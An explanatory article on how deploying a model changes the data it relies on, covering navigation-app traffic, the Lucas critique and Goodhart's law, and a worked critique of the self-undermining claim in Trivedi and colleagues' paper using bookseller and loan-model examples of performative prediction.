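# How deploying an AI system changes the data it was trained on: endogenous non-stationarity and the train-test-deploy gap

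## Why past data can stop describing the world once a system is in use

Endogenous non-stationarity is change in a system's environment caused by deploying the system. The position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a problem in how developers build and test AI. A system learns from records made before anyone was using it. Once it is in use, people, organisations and other software may behave differently, and the records go out of date. Economists met the same problem in the 1970s, when governments tried to use statistical models to guide policy.

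Suppose a developer is building a navigation app for a town that 1,000 drivers cross each morning, 900 by the main road and 100 by a side street. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars on it, which comes to 28 minutes. The side street takes 12 minutes plus one for every 20 cars, which comes to 17. The developer collects several months of data and divides the mornings into two sets. A model learns to forecast travel times from one set, the training data. The developer withholds the other set, the test data, and uses it to check the trained model's forecasts. The model forecasts 17 minutes for the side street. This matches the test data, so the developer deploys the app, which means releasing it to drivers. The app's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, is to recommend the road with the lower forecast.

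If ten drivers switch to the side street, it takes 17.5 minutes and the advice was good. If 400 switch, the side street carries 500 cars and takes 37 minutes, while the main road now takes 20. The two roads take the same time, about 25 minutes, when about 257 cars use the side street. The data was accurate, but the 17 minutes it recorded was for a street that 100 drivers had found for themselves, and it includes no morning when an app recommended the street to everyone.

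Something close to this happened in Leonia, New Jersey, a town of about 9,200 people beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge. In 2017, navigation apps sent so many commuters through its narrow streets that residents could not get out of their driveways, according to *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues. The paper also describes similar jams in Italian mountain villages in October 2024. Leonia's police chief said more than 2,000 vehicles came from just one motorway exit. In January 2018 the town closed its side streets to non-residents at commuting hours, with fines of up to US$200, according to the South China Morning Post's *Little town near New York shuts its streets*.

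Leonia is probably not typical, though. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom, raising the share of drivers who follow the advice from none to all. At full adoption, the cars used 4 to 14 per cent fewer stretches of road, depending on city and service, and traffic moved mostly onto highways and main arteries rather than back streets. In heavy traffic in Milan, the Google Maps and TomTom routes cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. But in Rome, the benefit of Bing Maps peaked when a fifth of drivers followed it, and at higher adoption emissions rose to as much as 9 per cent above the level with no app. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services had to rely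 on typical traffic instead of live conditions. A real app receives live speeds and can send later drivers elsewhere, so these simulations represent a model that works from old records better than they represent a live navigation app.

### What an ordinary test assumes

Testing a model on held-out data can reveal that it has memorised its training examples without learning anything general, because such a model will do badly on cases it has not seen. But the test score is a guide to performance in use only if the cases that arrive after deployment resemble those in the test set, or in statistical terms, come from the same probability distribution. Splitting the records at random cannot check this, because both parts come from before the launch. Testing on the latest months is somewhat better, since it catches a drift already under way, but it too misses a change that begins with the launch.

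Trivedi and colleagues distinguish three assumptions that developers seldom state. Exogeneity means that the process producing the data doesn't depend on the system's policy. Stationarity means that the distribution stays the same from training to use. Under what the paper calls singleton framing, a developer treats the system as the only decision-maker and everyone else as part of the environment, with patterns to predict and exploit. These assumptions can fail separately. For example, January snow slows both roads whether or not anyone has an app, which violates stationarity but not exogeneity.

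Snow is an exogenous shift, meaning a change that would have happened without the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, gives the example of a hospital whose patients are older than those in its records because the population is aging, which would happen whether or not the hospital used a predictive model. Its example of an endogenous shift, one the system causes, is a model that sorts incoming patients by urgency and so changes when and how patients arrive.

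When a model has aged, the hospital can retrain it on newer records and expect the new version to work for a while. That remedy does not carry over to a shift the model itself caused, because the newer records reflect conditions under the old version, and installing the new one may change those conditions again. The hospital usually cannot tell from a log of results which kind of shift it faces, because many other things also changed after the launch. To isolate the model's effect, someone has to compare the results with those from similar conditions where the system was not in use. Cornacchia and colleagues could do this in a simulator by randomly assigning drivers to follow the app or ignore it. The drivers who ignored the app still sat in traffic with those who followed it, so the researchers expect their figures to understate the effect.

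### Different cases, or a different link

A predictor works from features, the facts it has about a case, to an outcome. Write x for the features and y for the outcome. The distribution of the data then splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor describes which cases occur, and the second describes how likely each outcome is for a given case. A change in only the first factor is called covariate shift, while a change in the second is called concept shift. Either shift can have exogenous or endogenous causes.

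The hospital that sorts patients by urgency faces covariate shift if the mix of arrivals changes while a given set of symptoms still points to the same illness. Its model remains accurate for the kinds of patients it predicted well before, but its average accuracy may fall if more patients now come from groups that were rare in the training data. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate concept shift with a model that estimates which patients are likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. Staff give the high-risk patients extra follow-up care that keeps them at home, so a high-risk patient with the same features as one from last year is now less likely to be readmitted. The side street in the navigation example also shows concept shift, because the same street at the same hour now takes 37 minutes, while the records show 17.

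One change in behavior can alter both the features and their relationship to the outcome, even though the formula separates the two. Fybish and Susnjak also imagine a patient who knows that high-risk patients receive more care and so exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview. They rightly class this mainly as a change in features. But the patient's health has not changed, so the recorded symptoms now go with a lower chance of readmission than before.

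### Who responds, and how fast

A counterparty is any person, organisation or algorithm whose behaviour affects a system's results and may change in response to the system. Trivedi and colleagues sort counterparties into those three groups and collect evidence on each.

Much of the evidence about people that Trivedi and colleagues cite concerns lost skill. Dahmani and Bohbot found that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps of their surroundings, and Galletta and colleagues found that writers with a spell-checker pay less attention to spelling. These studies show that people change, but not that the navigation app or the spell-checker then performs worse, so Trivedi and colleagues read too much into such cases by counting them as signs of deployed systems undermining themselves. A driver who can no longer find the way alone may well follow the app more closely, which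 would make that driver easier to predict.

Institutions respond by changing rules. When Leonia closed its streets, it made the app's records wrong a second time, because a route that had been slow was now illegal for most of the people requesting it. Universities responded to plagiarism detectors by revising honour codes and requiring students to submit their work to the software. They are now revising their rules again as students look for ways to get AI-written text past the detectors.

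Other algorithms retrain in response, or simply react to the same signal. One of the paper's examples is an electricity grid that sends price signals to automated appliances. Ramchurn and colleagues analysed scenarios in which many devices draw power at the same time when the price is low, then all stop when it spikes. Demand then swings, although the designers wanted it to be smooth.

People and AI agents can respond differently to the same message. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment with a choice between two roads. Some traffic advisories named only the road that had been less crowded in the previous round. Others added a warning that many drivers would see the same message and might switch, so that road could fill up. People given the warning still took the road, while AI agents avoided it. A forecaster who had learned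 the warning's effect from human drivers would therefore mispredict crowding if the drivers were AI agents.

The groups also adapt at different speeds. According to the paper, a company can retrain or reconfigure a model in days, while a comparable change might take an organisation months. People need weeks to years to learn new skills and routines, and legislation and social norms also change on that scale. Trivedi and colleagues expect institutions to be the slowest, usually with the longest-lasting effects, because a new rule applies to everyone who comes afterwards. They also describe an even slower process, in which people learn a trade with the system already present and never acquire the habits its designers took for granted. The timing of a measurement therefore matters. A check one week after launch will detect changes in other algorithms and perhaps in some users who adapt quickly,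 but it is a poor guide to the second year.

### Responses nobody intends

The patient who exaggerates symptoms is responding strategically, because the patient knows roughly how the system decides and acts to get a better result from it. When a follow-up visit keeps a patient out of hospital, we could call the effect mechanical, because the prediction led to an action that changed the outcome without the patient trying to influence the system. Mechanical effects can also make a prediction come true. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as forecast. The hospital can't judge the value of either model by its error rate, because the readmission model looks less accurate when it helps prevent readmissions, and the mortality model looks more accurate when its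 estimates contribute to deaths.

Researchers study both kinds of response under performative prediction, the theory of predictors whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), includes a car navigation system among its examples. Trivedi and colleagues write mainly about the strategic kind, which is harder to plan for. A hospital can measure the effect of a follow-up visit by giving visits to some patients and not others, and the result should hold as long as the visits stay the same. A strategic response depends on what people stand to gain and what they believe about the rule, so it can change each time the rule does.

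### Two warnings from economics

By the early 1970s, governments were comparing policies using large econometric models, which are sets of equations fitted to past data. Many of these models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such comparisons were worthless even when the models fitted the past well. The equations summarise decisions by households and firms. Those decisions depend on expectations, which depend on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes the relationships described by the equations used to evaluate it.

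His treatment of inflation shows the mechanism. A producer who sees the price of their goods rise cannot tell at once whether those goods have become more valuable, in which case it pays to make more, or whether all prices are going up, in which case it does not. The producer has to guess, partly from past inflation. Averaged over the economy, and with b standing for a positive number, this gives roughly

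output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If b is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent, a year of 4 per cent inflation brings output 1 per cent above trend. An economist who plots output against inflation for years when expectations stay at 2 per cent finds a reliable upward slope, and adding more such years only confirms it. The government therefore aims for 4 per cent inflation every year to raise output. Producers come to expect 4 per cent, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output returns to trend with inflation twice as high. The slope b can also change. In Lucas's derivation, it shrinks as the general price level becomes more volatile, because producers learn to attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

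Lucas granted that the models were good at forecasting a few quarters ahead, but he argued that this success is no evidence about what happens under a different policy. A developer with an excellent test score is in much the same position. People's response to a policy can also strengthen its effect, as in Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment. Economists had estimated the credit's effect as if firms believed any credit to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one, so the earlier estimates were too low.

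Charles Goodhart's warning came out of practical experience at about the same time. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, with results that Goodhart (1984) called troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management*. Central banks in several countries were then starting to set targets for the quantity of money, and each chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

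Goodhart later described the remark, in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The oil shock of 1973–74 weakens the evidence, because it was exogenous and disturbed all these relationships. Comparing the chosen measures with the others gives better evidence, but the banks had picked whichever measure looked steadiest, and the steadiest-looking of several noisy relationships will usually prove less steady afterwards, even if nobody acts on it. That effect would bring the chosen measure back towards the others but would not by itself make it the worst of them, so if Goodhart's impression was right, there was also another cause.

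Lucas explains why the relationship changes, which Goodhart does not. Lucas's argument also applies to any change of policy that people take into account, even if no one has set a target. Unlike Lucas, Goodhart noted that the authorities respond to a target too. Having announced one, they want to report success, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate. Later writers extended his remark to measures and targets of every kind, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that this may have left the term ambiguous. The two claims differ most in their predictions. Goodhart predicts that the old relationship will collapse, while Lucas predicts that it will change by an amount and in a direction that depend on what people want and expect.

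## What the self-undermining claim says, and when it is true

Lucas and Goodhart were thinking of governments. Trivedi and colleagues extend the concern to any AI system that works among people, organisations and software that can respond to it. They criticise unilateral optimisation, which means improving one system's results while treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. They argue that this is self-undermining because "the more aggressively it exploits historical regularities, the faster other actors adapt", and the adaptation makes the regularities obsolete. An appendix gives definitions, a proposition and a short proof. The proof works once one of its conditions is tightened, but it establishes much less than the quoted claim.

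### From one decision-maker to many

Take a company whose software buys underpriced second-hand books from small online sellers and resells them. Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. It has states (which books are on offer, at what prices, and what the company has in stock), actions (which books to buy) and two functions. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ comes next if the company takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the profit. A policy π chooses the action in each state, and its value is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

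J(π) = expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Neither P nor R depends on π. The model includes the sellers only as a fixed tendency, within P, to list certain books at certain prices. This lets the company estimate P from old records and compare policies without trying them.

In a Markov game, every party has its own actions, policy and rewards, and the next state depends on all their actions. Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953, calling them stochastic games (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*). Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) proposed them for reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. It called the one-agent model a "solipsistic view", and Trivedi and colleagues used the same adjective in their title 32 years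 later.

The two models connect as follows. Write b for what the sellers do and σ for their policy. From the company's side, the probability of reaching s′ is an average over the sellers' possible actions:

P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ_π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The subscript on σ shows that the sellers have adapted to π. If the sellers change σ, the company sees different outcomes from the same action, even if the rules of the market, the P on the right, stay the same. Researchers have long known this as the moving-target problem. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to each agent having to learn something that depends on what the others are learning.

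A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy, but many Markov games have no policy that is best against every opponent, so a score means little unless one knows who the opponent was. Littman tested this with a simplified game of soccer on a grid of 20 squares. One program learned by playing an opponent that moved at random, and treated that opponent as part of the environment. It won 99.4 per cent of its games against the random player. Littman then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the program never scored against the challenger. A second program also trained against the random player, but chose its moves on the assumption that the opponent would make the most damaging reply. It won 99.3 per cent of its games against the random player and 35 per cent against its own challenger. If anything, the test against the random player favoured the first program, which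 scored far more often in the same playing time.

### Three definitions and a bookseller

Under Definition A.1 of Trivedi and colleagues, a learning problem has endogenous non-stationarity if deploying π changes the transitions or the rewards, so that P_π ≠ P or R_π ≠ R, because other parties make their best response to π. A best response is whatever behaviour serves a party best, given what the others are doing. Definition A.2 is the train-test-deploy gap:

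Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Here J_train is the policy's value under the historical P, and J_deploy is the same policy's value under P_π. A positive gap means the policy performs worse in deployment than the historical data indicated.

A gap doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake, since a policy can fall short of its forecast and still be the best one available. The self-undermining property, Definition A.3, therefore concerns changes of policy. Let θ stand for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the policy. The gradient ∇J_train is the direction in which to move θ to raise J_train fastest. The property holds at θ if

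∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

The dot product multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the products. If the total is negative, a small step in the direction that most improves performance on past data makes performance in deployment worse. With one parameter, the gradients are slopes, and the total is negative when one curve rises where the other falls.

Now give the bookseller a single number to choose: x, the thousands of books it buys each month. (In this section x is no longer a set of features.) Counting money in thousands of dollars, suppose that past purchases earned a margin of 10 on each thousand books and that handling costs come to x²/2. Then

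J_train(x) = 10x − x²/2

The slope is 10 − x, so a developer working from the records picks x = 10 and expects to earn 50. But the records come from a time when nobody was buying in bulk. Once the software is running, sellers notice that some books go within minutes of listing, and they raise their prices. Say this cuts the margin by kx:

J_deploy(x) = x(10 − kx) − x²/2

With k = 0.5 this simplifies to 10x − x². At x = 10 the margin has halved to 5, so the company takes in 50, spends 50 on handling and earns nothing. Its best choice after deployment is x = 5, which earns 25. Between 5 and 10, J_train rises while J_deploy falls, so the property holds. It fails outside that range because both curves rise below 5 and fall above 10.

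| How sellers respond | k | Forecast at x = 10 | Earned at x = 10 | Best x in use | Earned there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise prices a lot | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Raise prices a little | 0.1 | 50 | 40 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| Give small discounts | −0.05 | 50 | 55 | 11.1 | 55.6 |

When k is 0.1, the company earns a fifth less than it expected. Yet if it had known exactly how sellers would respond, it would have earned only 1.7 more, so the old records led it to nearly the right decision. When k is −0.05, sellers offer discounts because they value a steady customer, and the company earns more than it forecast.

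Definition A.3 is also satisfied in the last row, for x between 10 and 11.1, even though nobody there is exploiting anybody. A company already buying 11,000 books a month would conclude from the old records that it should buy fewer, and would lose a little by doing so. The definition covers any point where the two slopes have opposite signs, which in a one-parameter example like this is the stretch between the two peaks. It doesn't distinguish a system that pushes too hard from one that doesn't push hard enough.

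### The proposition and its proof

Proposition A.4 gives conditions meant to guarantee the property. It assumes that the other parties make best responses to the policy and that these responses are differentiable in θ. It also assumes that a change that improves results on past data would improve results in use if the other parties did not adapt, and that their adaptations harm the deployer. Trivedi and colleagues state that the property then holds if the responses are sensitive enough to θ.

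The proof uses the chain rule, which applies when a quantity depends on θ both directly and by way of something else that depends on θ. Write π_j for the policy of another party j:

dJ_deploy/dθ = (∂J_deploy/∂θ with the others fixed) + Σ_j (∂J_deploy/∂π_j) × (dπ_j/dθ)

The first term is the direct effect of the change. The sum is the indirect effect, in which each party contributes how much its behaviour matters to the deployer times how much that behaviour moves. By assumption, the direct effect is positive and the indirect effect is negative. If the responses are large enough, the indirect effect outweighs the direct effect and J_deploy falls. With many parameters, one moves θ along ∇J_train. J_train then rises at the rate ‖∇J_train‖², which is positive, while J_deploy changes at the rate ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy, which the chain rule shows is negative when the responses are large enough, as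 Definition A.3 requires.

Let m = kx be the cut in the bookseller's margin, so that J_deploy = x(10 − m) − x²/2. The direct effect of buying more is 10 − m − x. Each unit of m costs the company x, and m rises by k for each unit of x, so the indirect effect is −kx. At x = 6 and k = 0.5, the direct effect is 10 − 3 − 6 = 1 and the indirect effect is −3, so earnings in use fall at a rate of 2 while the forecast rises at a rate of 4. With k = 0.1 at the same x, the direct effect is 3.4 and the indirect effect is −0.6, so buying more still raises earnings in use.

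These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the company kept retraining on fresh records, it would settle at x = 6.7. Above that point, sellers with k = 0.5 have raised prices so much that the direct effect is also negative. The assumption about the direct effect then fails, but the property still holds up to x = 10.

An earlier paper, *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021), splits the gradient in the same way, into a part for the model and a part for the data's response, but uses the split as a remedy. Its method estimates the response from samples and follows the whole gradient. A bookseller who could measure k could do the same and would stop at x = 5.

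### Which way the others move, and how far

The body of the paper states the claim without conditions: "For any AI operating in such environments, unilateral optimization is self-undermining." The proposition cannot support a claim this broad, because two of its conditions are that the responses harm the deployer and that they are large, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

The condition on size is also too weak, because Trivedi and colleagues measure the responses by a norm, ‖dπ/dθ‖, which records how far the others move but not in which direction. Suppose k is −0.5. A price rise would still hurt the company, so the condition about harm holds as they write it in symbols (∂J_deploy/∂π_j < 0), and the response is as large as in the first row of the table. But sellers are now cutting prices, and at x = 10 the company earns 100 instead of nothing. The proof needs the whole indirect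 effect to be negative and large, which is clearly what Trivedi and colleagues mean by harmful adaptation. The condition is easy to fix, but the fix puts still more of the conclusion into the assumptions.

In a zero-sum game such as Littman's soccer, one side's gain is the other's loss, so any opponent who learns to respond better is certain to hurt the program. Most markets and public services aren't zero-sum. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) shows that a firm can profit from people's responses by steering them. For example, a video platform might reward creators for consistency, which makes their videos' popularity easier to predict and advertising on them easier to sell. This may be bad for creators or viewers, but it doesn't undermine the platform.

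Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause. A firm that trains on past data does worse than one that accounts for people's responses, but they prove that the gap has an upper bound that shrinks with the firm's performative power. They compare a firm with very little of this power to a small trader, who can take the market price as given because their trades won't move it. In their model, competition lowers performative power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to bring it to zero. The same reasoning applies to the navigation example in the previous section, where the recorded 17 minutes is reliable for one driver who tries the side street but not for an app that sends 400 drivers there. So k depends on the deployer's position as well as on how readily other people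 respond.

It also matters whether people's responses change smoothly as the system changes. In the standard model of people who adjust to a classifier, each person changes their features only if the benefit exceeds the cost, so a tiny change in the rule can make many people move at once. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the theory, notes that such jumps are often unrealistic and describes a model with noisy responses that smooths them out. Trivedi and colleagues rely on a similar smoothing, but they also expect more capable systems to provoke sudden regime shifts, where the derivative in their proof doesn't exist. For example, if sellers take no notice until the company buys 8,000 books a month and then cut its margin by 5, earnings in use drop from 48 to 8 at that point. Below it the two slopes are identical, so the drop can't be predicted from any gradient there.

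### Where the definition fails

A developer normally trains until no small change brings further improvement, at which point ∇J_train is zero. Its dot product with ∇J_deploy is then also zero, whatever ∇J_deploy is, but Definition A.3 requires a negative dot product. So the bookseller's policy is not self-undermining at x = 10, where the forecast is 50 and earnings are 0. The definition covers points on the way to x = 10 but excludes x = 10 itself, even though the gap, kx², is larger there than at any earlier point in training.

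Comparing whole updates solves this problem. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study agents that propose changes to their own policies and use a quick test to decide which to adopt. For each update, the paper compares the new policy's gain over the old one on the test with its gain after deployment, where each policy is evaluated under the conditions it creates. An update reverses if it produces a gain on the test but a loss after deployment. Suppose the bookseller goes from x = 2 to x = 10 with k = 0.5. The forecast rises from 18 to 50, while earnings in use fall from 16 to 0. The update is clearly a mistake, but it does not meet Definition A.3 at either end, because at x = 2 both curves are rising and at x = 10 one is flat.

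Wang and colleagues also distinguish what a new policy would earn under the conditions the old policy produced from what it earns once others have responded. If sellers kept the prices they had set when the company was buying 2,000 books, setting x = 10 would earn 40, which is 24 more than the old policy. This policy would therefore look successful in a trial that ended before sellers reacted.

A test can also perform well on policies in general and still mislead a developer. Suppose it ranks a thousand policies correctly, except that it swaps two adjacent ones. Its average error is tiny, but if the improvement process always proposes moving from the better of those two to the worse, the test will approve the wrong change every time. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this, which is a reason to judge a test on the updates a developer actually considers.

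In their simulations, which covered two small poker games and a multi-agent test suite, no choice was best in both the test and deployment for 51 of 90 decisions. The researchers chose these environments because the opponents adapt, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in deployed systems in general.

### "More aggressively" and "faster"

In Proposition A.4, Trivedi and colleagues measure "sufficiently aggressive exploitation" by how much the others respond to a small change in θ. In the example that response is k, a property of the sellers. A company buying 9,000 books a month pursues the same bargains equally hard whether k is 0.5 or 0.1, but by this measure it is five times as aggressive when k is 0.5. For a given k, the measure is also the same at x = 1 as at x = 9. The damage does grow with x, because a price rise costs more to a company that buys more books.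 The example therefore supports the idea that pushing harder makes things worse, but through the factor ∂J_deploy/∂π_j, which the proposition requires only to be negative.

The formula has no term for "faster", because J_deploy describes a world in which everyone has already responded. To include time, suppose that sellers close half of the remaining gap to their final prices each month, with k = 0.5. A company that buys 10,000 books a month then earns 50 in the first month, 25 in the second and 12.5 in the third. One that buys 5,000 earns 37.5, then 31.3, then 28.1. The bigger buyer has earned more in total after two months but less after three, so whether it has undermined itself depends on how long it planned to stay in business.

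In this version the bigger buyer loses more margin in the first month, 2.5 against 1.25, but in both cases the sellers are halfway through their adjustment by the end of that month. For them to finish sooner when the company buys more, we'd also have to assume that sellers react more quickly to a bigger buyer. That is plausible, since a bigger buyer is easier to notice.

*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) describes a game in which an advantage can shrink as it is used. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two. If the player also takes two, four are left, and the opponent wins by taking one but loses by taking two. The player's whole advantage is the chance that the opponent makes this mistake. That chance falls each time the opponent meets the position,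 so past wins overstate the player's chance of winning the next game.

Lyu and Xu cap the fall in a strategy's chance of winning at λ per game. If that chance starts a margin Δ above the player's target, it stays at or above the target for at least Δ/λ games. With a margin of 0.10 and a λ of 0.002, that is at least 50 games. Practice games give the player evidence about the strategy but also teach the opponent, and the evidence is always one game behind, because the opponent can still change after the last practice game. Lyu and Xu prove that the stopping time must include some private randomness, because an opponent who can work out when the player will stop practising can repair the weakness just before the game that counts. Their λ is only an upper limit and doesn't depend on how intensely the player exploits the weakness, whereas the claim by Trivedi and colleagues would need λ to rise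 with that intensity.

The measured effect of a deployment also depends on how long the data have had to react. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) deals with data that settle only some time after a deployment, so its method has to estimate the long-run response from samples that don't yet show it. Wang and colleagues found that in Leduc, one of their poker games, 2.5 per cent of the updates that looked like improvements on the test were harmful after opponents had taken one step of adaptation, and 51.7 per cent were harmful after eight.

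### From greater capability to a larger gap

The paper's title is about superintelligence, so it matters a lot whether the problem gets worse as systems improve, not just whether it can happen. Trivedi and colleagues accept that the gap may stay small for weak systems, but they argue that deeper exploitation by stronger ones gives others more reason to adapt. However, the proposition has no term for capability, and in the appendix they say only that stronger policies "can" do worse.

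The bookseller example agrees with them if better software halves handling costs to x²/4. A developer using the old records then picks x = 20 and expects a profit of 100. With k = 0.5, the sellers wipe out the margin and the company loses 100, whereas before it broke even. The gap between expected and actual profit grows from 50 to 200. But a developer who accounted for the sellers' response would pick x = 6.7 and earn 33, up from a previous maximum of 25. Greater capability therefore makes the uninformed choice worse and the informed choice better. This result also depends on k staying at 0.5. Software good enough to halve handling costs might also spread its purchases so widely that few sellers notice, or share enough of the profit that they welcome it.

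To defend this step, Trivedi and colleagues cite financial markets, where traders compete away the patterns they find, epidemics, where people change their behaviour after hearing a forecast, and language models that retaliate or fail to coordinate in repeated games. These examples show that such responses can make sophisticated methods fail. But as the paper presents them, none compares the gap for a weaker and a stronger system in the same setting, which is the evidence required to support the claim about capability. Whether a system could become capable enough to foresee the responses is a separate question.

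Models of competing AI providers come closer to showing self-undermining. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) simulates companies that compete for users by predicting accurately. Before the companies respond to one another, richer data means better predictions and higher welfare for users. After they respond, welfare is at its maximum of 1 if they can use only two features of the data, but 0.84 if they can use all of them. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) reports that scale can have a similar effect when providers have reason to choose similar models and so fail the same users. In both studies, better technology leaves users worse off once everyone has responded, but a provider may be no worse off. Definition A.3 compares the deployer's results with the deployer's forecast. These studies therefore support a concern about society that the paper also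 raises, but not the claim that optimisers defeat themselves.

### A version that holds

Definition A.2 contains a better formulation than Definition A.3. Since J_deploy is J_train minus the gap, any change of policy satisfies

gain in use = gain on past data − growth of the gap

An update backfires exactly when it widens the gap by more than it improves the result on past data. If k = 0.5 and the bookseller moves from x = 2 to x = 10, the forecast rises by 32 but the gap grows by 48, from 2 to 50, so earnings fall by 16. If k = 0.1, the gap grows by only 9.6, and the same update raises earnings by 22.4. This rule applies to large steps and at the training optimum, and it doesn't assume that responses are smooth or that they are best responses.

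The equation is true by definition, so it can't show whether gaps grow in practice. The defensible empirical claim is conditional. If a system profits at others' expense, and they can see what it is doing and have a practical way to respond, then the gap should grow as the system takes more, and a developer who relies on old records will tend to push the system past its most profitable point. Where the system is a small part of its market, or where people gain by working with it, past data may be a good enough guide. Only a comparison made in deployment, after the others have responded, can show which case applies. A launch that falls short of its forecast is not enough evidence, because the bookseller with k = 0.1 also earned less than forecast even though its choice was close to the best available.

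## A loan model retrained on the data it changes

When each new version of a system changes the data again, its developer may have to keep retraining it. Performative prediction is largely the study of this cycle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* traces the theory to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, who asked when repeated retraining converges and how good the resulting model is.

The survey's main example is a bank that trains a model on records of past customers' finances and of who defaulted, meaning failed to repay. The model estimates each new applicant's risk of default, and the bank lends to those whose estimated risk is low enough. Using the model can change the data in two ways. The bank may charge risky customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default than the model estimated. It could perhaps deal with this by including the interest rate among the model's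 inputs. Customers may also change their payment patterns to get a better score, and then the patterns in the old records no longer indicate who will repay. The survey describes this second problem as harder to fix.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ again stand for the model's parameters, and z for one customer's record, including whether the customer repaid. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that customer. The distribution map D gives, for each θ the bank might deploy, the distribution D(θ) of the records that would follow. The performative risk is the average loss on those records:

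PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the records it produces. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk.

A stable model, θ_S, meets a different condition. It is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θ_S = the θ with the lowest average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ_S)

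In this formula the records stay the same while θ varies. If the bank deploys a stable model and then retrains, it gets the same model, and the loss it measures in use is the loss it expected. But another model might have had a lower loss on the records that its own deployment would have produced.

The bookseller in the previous section, whose margin falls to 10 − kx when it buys x thousand books a month, shows the difference. If the latest records show a margin of m, the software treats m as fixed and maximises mx − x²/2, so it sets x = m. Each retraining therefore sets the next x to 10 − kx. With k = 0.5, the stable choice is x = 6.67, where the margin is also 6.67. The company then earns 22.2, compared with 25 at the optimum of x = 5. Buying less would appear to reduce its earnings, because the records at x = 6.67 contain only the margin of 6.67 and no data on what sellers would charge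 a smaller buyer.

A developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, retraining once on the resulting data and seeing whether the model changes. Checking that a model is optimal is much harder, because the developer has to know how every other candidate would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

### Following the retraining

Suppose the company starts at x = 10, the value based on the original records. With k = 0.5, successive retrainings give 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.88, approaching 6.67. Monthly earnings go from 0 to 25, then to 18.8, 23.4 and 21.5. The first retraining happens to reach the optimum, and the next moves away from it. At x = 5 the records show a margin of 7.5, so the software forecasts earnings of 28.1 from buying 7,500 books. The company actually earns 18.8. The forecast errors shrink with each retraining until the forecast is right, but earnings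 are then lower than the 25 the company made after the first retraining.

With k = 1, the company alternates between 10 and 0. It buys heavily, the margin disappears, it stops buying, and the margin returns. It loses 50 every other month, although a stable choice exists at x = 5. If k is above 1, the company moves away from its stable choice even if it starts near it. With k = 1.2, the stable choice is about 4.5. A company that starts at 5 moves to 4, 5.2, 3.8 and then 5.5, and the swings grow until it also alternates between 10 and 0.

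| k | What retraining does | Stable x | Earned there | Optimal x | Earned there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | Settles | 10.5 | 55.4 | 11.1 | 55.6 |
| 0.1 | Settles | 9.1 | 41.3 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| 0.5 | Settles | 6.7 | 22.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | Alternates between 10 and 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 1.5 | Moves away from the stable x | 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

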